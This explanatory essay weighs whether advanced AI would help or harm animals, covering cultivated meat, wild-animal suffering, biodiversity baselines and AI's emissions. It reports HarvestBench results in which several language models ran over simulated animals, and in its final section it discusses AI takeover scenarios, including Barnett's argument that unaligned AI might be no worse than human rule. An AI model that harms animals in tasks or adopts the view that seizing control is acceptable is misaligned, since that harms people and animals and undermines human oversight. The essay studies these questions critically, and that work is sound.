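Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors. Many optimists assume that AI would make it cheap enough to end animal farming. *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a Rethink Priorities report by Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), checks that assumption against each of the industry's obstacles over roughly the next five years, excluding transformative AI.

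The cost of producing cultivated meat has fallen a lot. The liquid that feeds the cells could cost $0.63 a litre, according to a peer-reviewed analysis funded by the producer Believer Meats, and one company claims a cost of $0.07. The Australian firm Vow built a 20,000-litre bioreactor for under $1 million. Yet supplying 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry. At the same productivity, replacing all meat would take roughly 3,700 to 14,700 times that capacity. Believer Meats won US regulatory approval and built a plant with capacity for 12,000 tonnes a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after allegedly leaving $34 million in construction bills unpaid.

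AI can help with the biology, for example by predicting which nutrients make cells grow fastest. Moulange and McAuliffe found that companies use it far less than they could, mainly because they keep their data secret and little is public. More capable AI won't fix the data shortage by itself, though automated laboratories might produce the missing data. Moulange and McAuliffe also estimated that AI could cut perhaps 6 to 12 months from a regulatory approval that takes two and a half years.

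Researchers found no obvious way for AI to overcome political opposition to cultivated meat. Eight American states, home to about 75 million people, have banned its sale, and so have Italy and Hungary. Campaigners against the bans could use AI, but so could meat producers, who have more money and data. These findings are a poor guide to what a much more powerful AI could do in a laboratory, but a better guide to obstacles that depend on voters.

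### Richer consumers

People might not buy cultivated meat even if it were a perfect substitute for meat from animals. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* estimates an 80% chance that cultivated meat is developed if transformative AI arrives, and a 40% chance that it then supplies most meat, for a combined 32% chance that AI ends factory farming. The essay responds to a more optimistic writer who used 80% and 70%, which gives 56%.

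One essay argues that the technology that would make cultivated meat cheap would also make ordinary meat cheap, by automating farms and improving breeds. A rich person who could eat either kind for a year for about $10 would ignore a difference of 25 cents and choose whichever they liked. At present, according to the essay, only 13% of consumers would choose cultivated meat. Some commenters replied that producers might switch before consumers did, to avoid disease outbreaks and the cost of slaughterhouses. Others expected farming to end because biological humans would no longer be a major part of the population.

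Wealth could also help animals without changing anyone's diet, because richer customers would barely notice the extra cost of treating animals well. Bollard objects that the world can already afford to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. As incomes rose in the past, people ate more meat and farms became more intensive.

Several voters expected things to get worse for animals before they got better. Whether that would be a net gain depends on timing. If AI doubled the amount of farming for 15 years and then ended it, animals would endure as much farming as in 30 years at today's level. That would be better than a future without AI only if farming would otherwise have continued at today's level for more than 30 years.

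### Fixing today's values in place

Eckerström Liedholm thinks AI is most likely to go well for humans if developers align it with something close to the average person's values today. Those values permit factory farming, and AI could lock them in. He cites a review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare in the document describing how its model Claude should behave.

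Eckerström Liedholm warns against making strongly pro-animal values an AI's overriding goal. An AI that simply added up welfare might treat human welfare as negligible compared with that of the tiny crustaceans in the sea. Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, preferred an AI that accepts correction, because present values are probably mistaken and people need time to improve them. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering replied that whoever controlled such an AI might never allow those values to improve. An AI that accepts correction therefore leaves room for better values only if control over it stays widely shared.

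### Why wild animals dominate the count

By rough estimates, there are about a million billion wild vertebrates, mostly fish, and about 10 billion billion wild arthropods, such as insects and crustaceans. That is perhaps 2,000 wild vertebrates and 20 million wild arthropods for every farmed animal alive. Even if an arthropod's welfare range were a millionth of a human's, the combined range of all arthropods would be more than a thousand times humanity's.

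Buhler pointed out that AI would not necessarily make the most difference for the most numerous animals. Ending farming would completely relieve every farmed animal, while even an ambitious programme in the wild might reach few of the animals there. Another voter noted that the balance between wild and farmed animals could change, so the larger group today may not remain the larger one.

### Are wild lives bad?

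The philosopher Oscar Horta and the writer Brian Tomasik argue that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature, mainly because of how animals reproduce. In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that survive to replace them. A fish may lay thousands of eggs, so nearly all the young that hatch soon starve, fall ill or get eaten. If most lives are little more than an early and painful death, a typical life contains more suffering than happiness.

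Buhler also argues that natural selection may favour suffering directly, because punishment often motivates animals better than reward does. He suggests that this kind of evolutionary reasoning may be more reliable than impressions from watching individual animals.

The main reply is that counting lives exaggerates the share of suffering, because lives that end early contain very little experience. Suppose a pair of fish has 1,000 young, of which 998 live for one day at a welfare level of −0.5 and two live for two years at +0.3. The short lives add up to −499 and the long ones to +438, so the total is −61. If half of the 998 die as eggs, before they can feel anything, the total becomes about +188. Nobody has measured these quantities for any wild fish.

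The theoretical case that suffering predominates in nature has also weakened. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model in 1995 that seemed to show this, but in 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in it, and the corrected model leaves the question open. Eckerström Liedholm, who studies wild animals professionally, thinks it somewhat more likely than not that their lives are bad overall, but describes himself as very uncertain. His view seems about right, because pessimists have shown that nature contains an enormous amount of suffering but not that it outweighs everything else.

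### Helping nature, or exporting it

Advanced AI might give people a way to reduce suffering in the wild, which hardly anyone now knows how to do safely. Stewart imagined telling an AI to stop hyenas from eating baby gazelles alive while preserving the beauty of nature and the complexity of ecosystems. Most people feel some pity for the gazelle, so they might give the order if it required no sacrifice from them. But many also value nature because people leave it alone, and an AI aligned with that preference would not intervene.

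AI might also enable people to settle other planets and take ecosystems with them. If wild animals' lives are bad, this could outweigh everything else in the comparison. If all the suffering of Earth's wild animals counts as one unit, a 50% chance of ending it would prevent an expected half a unit, whereas a 1% chance of creating 1,000 similar planets would add an expected ten. The number of wild animals on Earth can't fall below zero, as Eckerström Liedholm notes, but the number of planets that could hold them is vast.

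A participant called Jo concluded from this reasoning that a good outcome for humans would be bad for animals on average. Jo expected animals to do better with advanced AI in most scenarios, whether or not it stayed friendly to humans. But a human-friendly AI seemed at least ten times as likely as a rogue one to spread wildlife, and Jo thought the small chance of such a huge disaster outweighed the likely benefits. Tremlett countered that only the most capable AI could transform planets and that such AI may be the hardest to align, so alignment might have failed in most worlds where AI spreads wildlife. Jo replied that less advanced technology might be enough.

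If wild animals' lives are good, the conclusions of this argument reverse. The 1,000 planets would be AI's greatest benefit to animals, and destroying habitats on Earth to build on the land would harm them.

### How today's models treat animals

Researchers can't yet test the values of future AI, but they can observe what current models do when animals are in the way. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine language models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or steer around it, which usually took two units from a tank of about 200. The instructions said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score but didn't mention animals.

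When nine AI models drove a tractor to harvest corn, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. All nine avoided nearly all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Terra also harvested the most corn, so sparing animals did little to reduce its harvest.

How often the models spared the animals depended heavily on the instructions. Five of the six models that reason before answering had kill rates below 6%. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the sentences about morality, all six ran over more than 84% of the animals. When they kept those sentences but added four lines about how the tractor works, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 4% to 39%.

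All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, possibly because farm animals are a farmer's property. In written answers, the bias can instead be against farm animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models readily detect discrimination against animals but often treat it as acceptable, especially when the animals are farmed.

In a second test, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, asked ten models to book holiday activities for customers who never mentioned animals, so the models saw no explicit choice between an animal and a cost. A request for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, for example, returned two options involving fighting bulls and five harmless ones, including a flamenco show. Random choices would have avoided harm 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5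 and GLM-5.2 only 19%.

Those scores don't show that the models prefer cruelty, because the researchers designed each harmful option to match the customer's request best. A model that ignored animals and only tried to please the customer would also score below 65%. The more informative result is that the models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often when the instructions described the agent's employer as a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" on its trips.

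Researchers also use written tests such as ANIMA, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes as 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions. But a good score on one test may be a poor predictor of the score on another. Of the four models given both the harvest and travel tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking trips and worst at sparing animals in the field.

These results support Wildeford's doubts about the causal reading. The models can take animals into account, but whether they do depends largely on who writes their instructions, and a slaughterhouse company has little reason to mention morality in them. Future systems may have more stable values, but these tests give no evidence that those values would favour animals.

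### When nobody knows the sign

Buhler voted 0% on the motion, but he did not believe that AI would go badly for animals. He argued that many considerations are large enough to reverse a forecast, and that any forecast has surely missed some. Even someone who had found them all would have to weigh conflicting evidence by opaque judgement calls, and he saw little reason to think these would do better than chance. He concluded that nobody should choose what to work on by assuming that AI will go well or badly for animals.

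One reply to Buhler is that unknown considerations could push either way, so they don't change the best estimate. If known effects add up to +2 and unknown ones are equally likely to add or subtract 100, the average is still +2. But Buhler can fairly ask what supports the assumption of equal likelihood, and whether the +2 was more than a guess.

Narrowing the question to farmed animals is more promising. Forecasters have data on animal numbers, the price of substitutes and the effects of welfare laws, so their judgements about farms could be better than chance. Buhler could answer that changes on farms also affect wild animals. Less farming would free land for wildlife, for example, and nobody knows whether that would be good. This is a serious problem for judging AI's effect on all animals together, but not for judging its effect on hens alone.

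Because we don't know whether advanced AI would be good or bad for animals overall, the best approach is to identify which choices would be hard to undo. Spreading ecosystems to other planets might be irreversible, whereas people who waited could still do it if they later learned that wild animals' lives are good. The same is true of making any set of values permanent. Eckerström Liedholm concludes from his own uncertainty that it is extremely valuable to find out whether wild lives are good and to avoid deciding prematurely.

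## Species, ecosystems and AI's environmental footprint

Adding up the welfare of individual animals leaves out the survival of species and ecosystems, which many conservationists care about more. By that measure, the last 50 frogs of a species matter no more than any other 50 frogs. The measure also leaves out AI's electricity use and the resulting carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions. Judging AI's effect on nature or the climate requires a baseline, and both were deteriorating long before AI data centres existed.

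### Threatened and extinct species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) assesses the extinction risk of individual species for its Red List. By December 2026 the list covered 180,090 species, 50,633 of them classed as threatened, according to Nitnaware's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*.

The number of threatened species is a poor measure of whether things are getting worse, because it grows as biologists assess more species. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reported that 28,338 of the 105,732 species assessed by July 2019 were threatened. Since then, the number of threatened species has risen by 79% and the number of assessed species by 70%, so the threatened share has only risen from 27% to 28%. We also can't apply the 28% to all life on Earth, because biologists didn't pick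 the assessed species at random. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives a share only for groups in which biologists have assessed more than 80% of known species.

IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, gave a much larger number in 2019, estimating that about a million species of animals and plants face extinction. It extrapolated this figure from a total of roughly 8 million such species, about 5.5 million of them insects. If 10% of the insects and 25% of the rest are threatened, the total is 1.2 million species, most of them still unnamed.

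Extinction rates need a baseline too, usually the rate before humans. The 2019 Red List recorded 873 extinctions since 1500. Spread over 105,732 species and 519 years, that is about 16 extinctions per million species per year. In 2015 Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues used a deliberately high background rate of 2, while Jurriaan de Vos and colleagues estimated 0.1. The recorded rate is 8 times the first figure and 160 times the second. It is probably too low, because it leaves out species that died out before anyone described them. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the current rate at 100 times the pre-human rate or more.

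### What the Living Planet Index measures

The best-known figure for wildlife is the Living Planet Index, which fell by 73% between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that the index is the average change across 35,803 monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Half of those populations shrank, 43% grew and 7% were stable. The index doesn't measure the number of animals lost or the number of species in decline, though newspapers often report that the world has lost 73% of its wildlife.

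The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the changes together, so a few collapsing populations can pull it down a long way. Here is an invented example with two populations.

| | 1970 | 2022 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population A | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Population B | 100 | 5 | −95% |
| All animals | 1,100 | 1,105 | +0.5% |

With equal weights, the index is √(1.1 × 0.05) = 0.23, a decline of 77%, even though there are slightly more animals than before. (The real index weights some populations more than others.) The collapse of population B is still bad, and a simple count of animals would not show it.

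The figures in successive editions can't be read as a trend either. The reported decline was 69% in 2022 and 73% in both 2024 and 2026, but Ritchie points out that almost none of the difference reflects declines in those years. Researchers had added populations and, after 2022, removed non-native species, which changed the estimates all the way back to 1970.

### Choosing a reference state

The Living Planet Index compares the present with 1970, a year chosen more for the availability of data than for anything about nature. It therefore leaves out whatever people had destroyed by then. Whalers had killed nearly all of the Antarctic's blue whales before 1970. Their slow recovery counts as a success against a 1970 baseline, even though there are still far fewer of them than in 1900.

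Another option is a baseline from before much human damage. The Biodiversity Intactness Index, which WWF also uses, estimates how much of a region's original biodiversity remains compared with pre-industrial conditions. But people had been clearing forests for thousands of years before industry, and hunters probably helped drive mammoths to extinction. A baseline from before any human influence would also have an ice-age climate.

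In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for what happens when scientists don't measure losses from a fixed date. Each generation takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal, so it doesn't count earlier losses. If a stock shrinks by 20% during each of four successive careers, 59% of the fish are gone by the end, but no scientist has seen a loss of more than 20%. A safety rule that compares each AI model only with the previous one can miss cumulative harm in the same way.

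Conservationists can also compare the present with a forecast. In April 2026 the IUCN classed both the emperor penguin and the Antarctic fur seal as Endangered (*Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change*, 2026). The seal population has fallen by 50% since 2000. The penguins are on the list because scientists expect melting sea ice to halve their population by the 2080s. Looking only at past declines would miss much of the danger to the penguins.

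### No net loss, compared with what?

Developers can also use a forecast of decline to excuse damage. Many governments let them destroy habitat if they "offset" the harm by protecting or restoring habitat elsewhere, with the aim of "no net loss". Suppose a forest covers 100 hectares, and forecasters expect illegal clearing to reduce it to 80 over 20 years. A mining company pays for guards, and 85 hectares survive. That is 15 hectares fewer than at the start but 5 more than the forecast. If the rules accept the forecast as the baseline, the company can claim credit for 5 hectares and clear that much forest for its mine.

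| Hectares of forest | Today | Forecast without the company | With the guards and the mine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarded forest | 100 | 80 | 85 |
| Mine site | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 85 | 85 |

The company has caused no net loss compared with the forecast, even though 20 hectares of forest have disappeared. That comparison is arguably fair to the company, which didn't cause the illegal logging. But it isn't good enough for a government that has promised to stop deforestation, because every such deal lets the forest keep shrinking as forecast.

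The arrangement also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the decline. If 85 hectares would have survived without guards, the credit is fictitious and the mine causes a loss of 5 hectares. In 2015, Martine Maron and colleagues found that Australian offset policies assumed rates of decline more than five times as steep, on average, as the recent rate of vegetation loss.

Under the with-and-without rule, the forecast is still the right baseline for finding out what the guards achieved or what advanced AI had done for the forest.

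### Does a species matter apart from its members?

All these measures assume that the loss of a species is bad, but philosophers disagree about why. Holmes Rolston thinks a species has value of its own, as a lineage that has often lasted for millions of years and that each animal or plant carries on for a short time. When a lion dies, another can take its place, but Rolston calls extinction "superkilling" because it also prevents all the births that would have followed.

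J. Baird Callicott reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by their effect on the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals. In a 1980 essay, Callicott accepted that this could require sacrificing individual animals for the good of the community. He later added that obligations to other people usually come first.

Peter Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy their lives have interests, and a species can do neither. On this view an extinction matters if it hurts somebody, for example by depriving other animals of food or people of a medicine. Tom Regan argues from rights instead of welfare, but he also assigns those rights to individuals, not species. If rescuers can save either the last two members of a rare species or one animal from a common species, and that one animal has more to lose by dying, Regan would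 have them save it.

The two sides disagree about a case Rolston discusses, from San Clemente Island, off California. Feral goats were eating three endangered plant species to extinction. Wildlife officials asked the US Navy, which owns the island, to shoot about 2,000 goats, several for each plant known to survive. Rolston thinks saving the plants justified the killing. Regan's principles forbid it, because they give rights to the goats but not to the plants. Singer's principles also count against it, unless the goats were going to starve anyway or other animals depended on the plants.

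Both positions are hard to accept fully. Health workers have nearly eradicated the Guinea worm, a parasite that causes people great pain, and hardly anyone thinks its extinction would be a tragedy. Rolston could reply that the worm's value is real but small compared with the suffering it causes. Now suppose one species of beetle replaced a thousand others in a remote forest, without changing the total happiness of the forest's animals or of any person. Singer would have to say that nothing of value had been lost, which many people find very hard to believe.

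Anyone comparing futures has to decide whether the loss of a species is bad in itself. Many of the species on the Red List are plants. On the individualist view, if 5,000 of these plant species went extinct in a future with AI, that future would be worse only because of the effects on beings that can feel. If wild animals' lives are mostly bad, losing their habitat could even be a gain on this view. On Rolston's view, the 5,000 extinctions would be a loss in themselves, however many hens lived happy lives.

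### The climate without more data centres

The world emitted an estimated 41.6 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The UN Environment Programme's total for that year, which includes methane and other greenhouse gases, was equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of CO₂.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes several scenarios for the future. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the website Carbon Brief, explains how they differ. The "current policies" scenario includes only measures that governments have already put into law or force. "Stated policies" adds those they have firmly worked out. The "net zero" scenario starts from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and works backwards to the actions needed to meet it, so it resembles the best attainable future.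 In its 2026 report, the IEA finds that CO₂ emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming.

A fall in emissions after 2025 would not show that AI had helped, because emissions might have fallen anyway. The IEA's scenarios don't show what would happen without AI, since they already include the growth of data centres.

### How much energy AI uses

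Data centres now use about 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or roughly 1.5% of the world's total. The IEA expects this to double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). An earlier IEA forecast put data centres' share of world electricity in 2030 at about 3% (PV Tech, *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*). Only part of this electricity is used for AI, because data centres also store files and stream films. But AI-focused centres are growing fastest, and the IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030 (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*).

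The table gives the emissions from this electricity as the IEA estimated them in 2025. The figure for rapid adoption comes from an article by IEA staff in RiEnergia. The last column shows each figure as a share of the world's CO₂ emissions in 2024.

| Data centres' emissions | Million tonnes of CO₂ a year | Share of 2024 world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate in 2025 | 180 | 0.4% |
| 2035, main forecast | 300 | 0.7% |
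| 2035, rapid adoption of AI | 500 | 1.2% |

In its 2026 report, the IEA expects these emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, to about 306 million tonnes if they started from 180 million. They would grow more slowly than electricity use because the power is getting cleaner, though very unevenly. According to Kitson, renewables should supply around 70% of data centres' electricity in the European Union by 2030, while natural gas supplies around 60% in the United States and coal supplies nearly half of the power for AI data centres in China.

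These figures also leave out the emissions from making chips and from the steel and cement in data centre buildings, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* notes. AI's direct footprint is still small globally, though it can be large for a town next to a new gas plant.

### Emissions that AI could prevent

AI can also cut emissions, for example by detecting methane leaks or running heating systems more efficiently. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing applications could avoid about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). That is around 1.4 billion tonnes, and about a fifth of it would be enough to cancel out the 300 million tonnes in the main forecast for data centres.

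But the 1.4 billion tonnes is an estimate of what could happen if companies adopted these tools widely, and nothing currently ensures that they will. The IEA warns in *AI and climate change* that the savings could be marginal and that rebound effects, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, could cancel them. So far the emissions are well ahead of the savings. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while energy companies struggled to adopt the tools that might reduce emissions, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

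AI's footprint and the emissions it could avoid have different baselines, so the 1.1 billion tonne difference between them is not an estimate of what AI will save. The footprint adds up the emissions from the electricity that data centres use, without comparing them with what would have happened otherwise. Avoided emissions are the difference between two forecasts, one with the AI tools and one without them, so they depend on what companies would have used instead. A factory that runs its furnaces with AI, for example, might otherwise have used ordinary software or no new controls.

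| Tonnes of CO₂ a year (invented) | No new controls | Ordinary software | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory | 1,000 | 940 | 900 |
| Computing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 946 | 910 |

AI saves 90 tonnes compared with no new controls, but only 36 if the factory would otherwise have bought the ordinary software. An inventory lists 10 tonnes for AI's computing in both cases, although choosing AI over the ordinary software adds only 4.

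An inventory can also understate a data centre's effect on emissions. If a data centre buys the whole output of an existing wind farm, its reported footprint may be close to zero. But the farm's previous customers still need electricity, and if a gas plant supplies it, the data centre has increased emissions.

Most of the extra power also goes to uses of AI that don't save emissions. Much of the recent growth in power use comes from video generation, reasoning models and AI agents. A country could use AI to find methane leaks without also using it to generate videos, so the emissions saved by finding leaks don't justify the emissions from generating videos.

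Both numbers may be poor guides to how advanced AI would affect emissions. If it sped up economic growth enough to raise the world's emissions by 1%, that would add 416 million tonnes a year, more than twice the 2025 estimate for all data centres. If it made clean energy much cheaper, it could cut emissions by many times that amount. The IEA's estimate of savings covers only existing applications, so it can't be used to judge which of these effects would be bigger.

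### Does AI emit less than a writer?

Comparing AI with the person it replaces seems to avoid these forecasts. In *The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans* (2024), Bill Tomlinson and colleagues calculated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon than a person per page of text. They assumed that a writer produces 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. An American's footprint is about 15 tonnes a year, or about 1,430 grams every 50 minutes. The footprint of someone in India is 1.9 tonnes a year, or about 180 grams every 50 minutes. The AI systems they studied emitted between 1 and 1.4 grams a page, including a share of the emissions from training the models.

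The arithmetic is sound, but the 1,430 grams includes the writer's heating, meals and travel. Nearly all of those emissions would occur even if AI produced the page, so they don't affect the difference between the two. The electricity for the writer's computer can change, and Tomlinson and colleagues put this at 27 grams a page for a laptop. The table compares the alternatives for an American, using 1.4 grams for the AI page and adding one minute for the person to write the prompt.

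| Emissions counted | Person writes the page | AI writes the page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the person's whole footprint | 1,430 g | 30 g |
| Only the laptop and AI, laptop switched off afterwards | 27 g | 1.9 g |
| Only what AI adds, laptop stays on for other work | 0 g | 1.4 g |

In the first row, counting a single minute of the user's time cuts AI's advantage from about 1,000 times to less than 50, even on the original method. AI still emits much less in the second row, which is the best case for the claim, but slightly more in the third. Replacing a writer with AI would not save the full 1,430 grams, because the writer would still be alive and producing emissions.

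The original figures are defensible as a measure of productivity. If AI writes the page, the writer can do something else in those 50 minutes, so the same number of people get more done with much the same emissions. This doesn't lower emissions, and it may raise them, depending on what the writer does instead. Driving a typical American car for about 100 metres, for example, would cancel the emissions saving in the second row.

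The 2024 figures also describe early chatbots that answered in one go. The IEA reports that the energy needed for each task is falling rapidly, but people are giving AI more demanding tasks, such as those done by agents. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out rebound effects, which could easily determine whether AI raises or lowers emissions. At 1.4 grams a page, someone who asks AI for 20 drafts instead of writing one page on a laptop emits more than the laptop would have.

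## Whether an AI takeover would be worse than human rule

People who fear misaligned AI expect it to seize power and destroy whatever gets in its way. A common retort is that humans have been doing this for thousands of years. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans have killed one another in enormous numbers, confined billions of animals and driven species extinct.
2. A misaligned AI that took control might do no worse.
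3. An AI takeover therefore need not be a loss overall.

The baseline here is human rule, and the argument begins by claiming that human rule is worse than people usually assume. The negative welfare total for people and farmed animals combined gives this claim some numerical support, and several philosophers have supported it on moral grounds.

### The charge against humankind

David Benatar argues against having children because of the harm humans do to others, an argument separate from his better-known one that coming into existence harms the person who is born. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and that because humans are such a species, we have a presumptive duty not to have children. He points to the many hundreds of millions of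 people who have died in mass killings, and to the 63 billion land animals and about 104 billion aquatic animals slaughtered each year. A good enough reason could override the duty, but Benatar doubts that people do enough good to provide one.

David E. Cooper reaches a similar verdict in *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018). According to a review, *Animals Misanthropy and Humanity*, the book criticises how people treat animals and also compares people unfavourably with them. *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (Kidd, 2021) defines misanthropy as systematic condemnation of humankind's moral character "as it has come to be", which need not involve hatred. A misanthrope has to show that human failings are both found nearly everywhere and built into how people live, because otherwise a defender of humanity could blame them on a few monsters or on unusual times, such as civil wars. Factory farming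 is strong evidence of such widespread and ingrained failings, because it depends on the ordinary purchases of billions of people.

None of this work is about AI, and it supports the first step much better than the second. Benatar's premise even counts against building misaligned AI, because it applies to any destructive species. Benatar illustrates it by imagining people who breed an animal that does as much damage as humans do, and nearly everyone would condemn those breeders. An AI that was "no worse than humans" would fit the description of that animal.

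### The past is the same in both futures

Humanity's record of harm matters only as evidence of what people would do next. It can't count directly in favour of a takeover, because that harm has already happened whichever future follows. Suppose people have caused 5,000 units of harm so far and would cause 1,000 more this century, while an AI that took over would cause 3,000. The total would be 6,000 if people stayed in charge and 8,000 if the AI took over. Comparing humanity's 6,000 with the AI's 3,000 makes the takeover look better only because it leaves the past 5,000 out of the total for a takeover.

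Being no worse than human rule is also a low standard. A takeover that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people, many times the death toll of all the mass killings Benatar describes.

The second step depends heavily on which humans would otherwise rule. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes this but points out that Davidson was comparing AI with a single person who controlled the world, not with democracies. A dictator might well be crueller than an AI with no interest in cruelty. Davidson also called today's AIs "really nice and ethical", but that is weak evidence about a takeover, because an AI that seized power by force would lack at least some of the virtues its makers had tried to give it.

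### Would nature survive?

After an AI takeover, the AI would need energy and matter for almost any large project. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how industrial expansion could kill people as a side effect, by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials, and either would also kill most wildlife. Some people find comfort in the thought that forests would reclaim the cities once humans had gone, but this is more plausible after a nuclear war, when nobody would be left to use the land.

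The usual reply is that such an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth. The planet intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth livable during rapid industrial growth might delay the AI by about a month. Even slight concern for humans could outweigh losses this small, so Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%.

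Yudkowsky answers that the owner of a $170 billion fortune doesn't send $77, about one part in 2.2 billion of it, to every stranger who would like it. The two arguments are compatible. Mercy would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, as Christiano's figures show, but the AI would still have to want to be merciful, and nobody knows whether it would.

For nature to outlive humanity, the AI would have to spare the planet but not the people on it. An AI with some wish to conserve nature might kill only the people because they, unlike forests, might be able to fight back. But an AI that cared enough to leave the Earth alone would probably leave some humans alive too. In one online exchange, a writer put the chance of nature surviving total human extinction by AI at under 0.1%, and a critic put it at about 1%. The critic's figure rose to tens of percentage points if a small number of humans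 survived as well.

Anyone who expects a takeover to be good for nature is therefore relying on an unlikely combination of events. How bad it would be to lose the biosphere depends on whether species matter in themselves and whether wild animals' lives are worth living.

### Would people have improved?

The with-and-without rule also credits human rule with any moral progress people would have made. Cooper argues that human failings are too entrenched to allow optimism about the future of animals. Kidd leaves more room for hope, arguing that a misanthrope need not believe that human nature is bad, only that present ways of life have corrupted it. Some misanthropes, Kidd adds, condemn the present by contrasting it with a better future.

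The earlier figures give a rough idea of how late an improvement could come and still matter. The combined welfare of people and farmed animals is −8.1 billion units a year, and that of people alone is +4.9 billion. If nothing changed for 50 years and animal farming then ended, the accumulated loss would be 405 billion units. Human welfare would offset that loss in another 83 years, and the total would be positive from then on. If animal farming never ended, the total would keep falling.

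If we consider only farmed animals, Buhler's earlier point applies, since a takeover that ended farming at once would spare them those 50 years. Moral progress would make human survival better for animals only if people did more than stop harming them. For example, people might relieve suffering in the wild, but they might also spread it to other planets, and human extinction would prevent both.

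### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that an AI's own welfare might matter as much as ours. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everybody would probably go on to build a civilisation. If the members of that civilisation were conscious and had their preferences satisfied, anyone adding up welfare impartially would have to count them.

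Barnett considers two reasons to expect less value from unaligned AIs than from aligned ones. The first is that unaligned AIs might not be conscious. He replies that consciousness doesn't seem to be a rare accident, since humans and octopuses both appear to have it even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Aligned and unaligned AIs would also learn from much the same human data, so there is little reason to expect only the aligned ones to be conscious.

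The second reason is that aligned AIs might share a human wish to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett doubts that many humans have this wish, because few people are utilitarians and most want to leave nature as it is even where a utilitarian would build on it. His verdict on aligning AI depends on the moral view used to judge it. He thinks alignment clearly benefits people alive today, but he finds it unclear whether it raises total welfare.

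| What matters | Aligning AI with human preferences | Delaying AI to make it safer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare of all beings, over the long run | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Survival of the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI threatens the species at all |
| People alive now | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

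One critic answered with a toy model in which there are a million possible values, humanity holds 1,000 of them, and one of those 1,000 is concern for everyone's welfare. An AI aligned with humanity would give that concern a weight of 1 in 1,000, while an AI with values drawn at random from the million would give it an average weight of 1 in a million.

The model assumes that an unaligned AI's values would be random, which Barnett denies. If the AI also had 1,000 values and half of them were copied from humanity's, the average weight would be about 1 in 2,000, so alignment would only double it. But the AI would also inherit human vices along with human ideals. If Cooper and Kidd are right about how deep our failings go, an AI that learned its values from us would be unlikely to escape them.

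Another critic thought Barnett was wrong about where most value would come from. A civilisation that sets out to create good lives may produce far more welfare from the same resources than one that creates them by accident. If 1% of resources went to that purpose and yielded 1,000 times as much welfare per unit as the other 99%, the 1% would account for over 90% of the total. The comparison would then depend on which civilisation had more agents who want to create good lives. The critic expected thoughtful humans to come closer than AIs to his own values, while Barnett saw no strong reason to favour either.

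### Is the case for delay really utilitarian?

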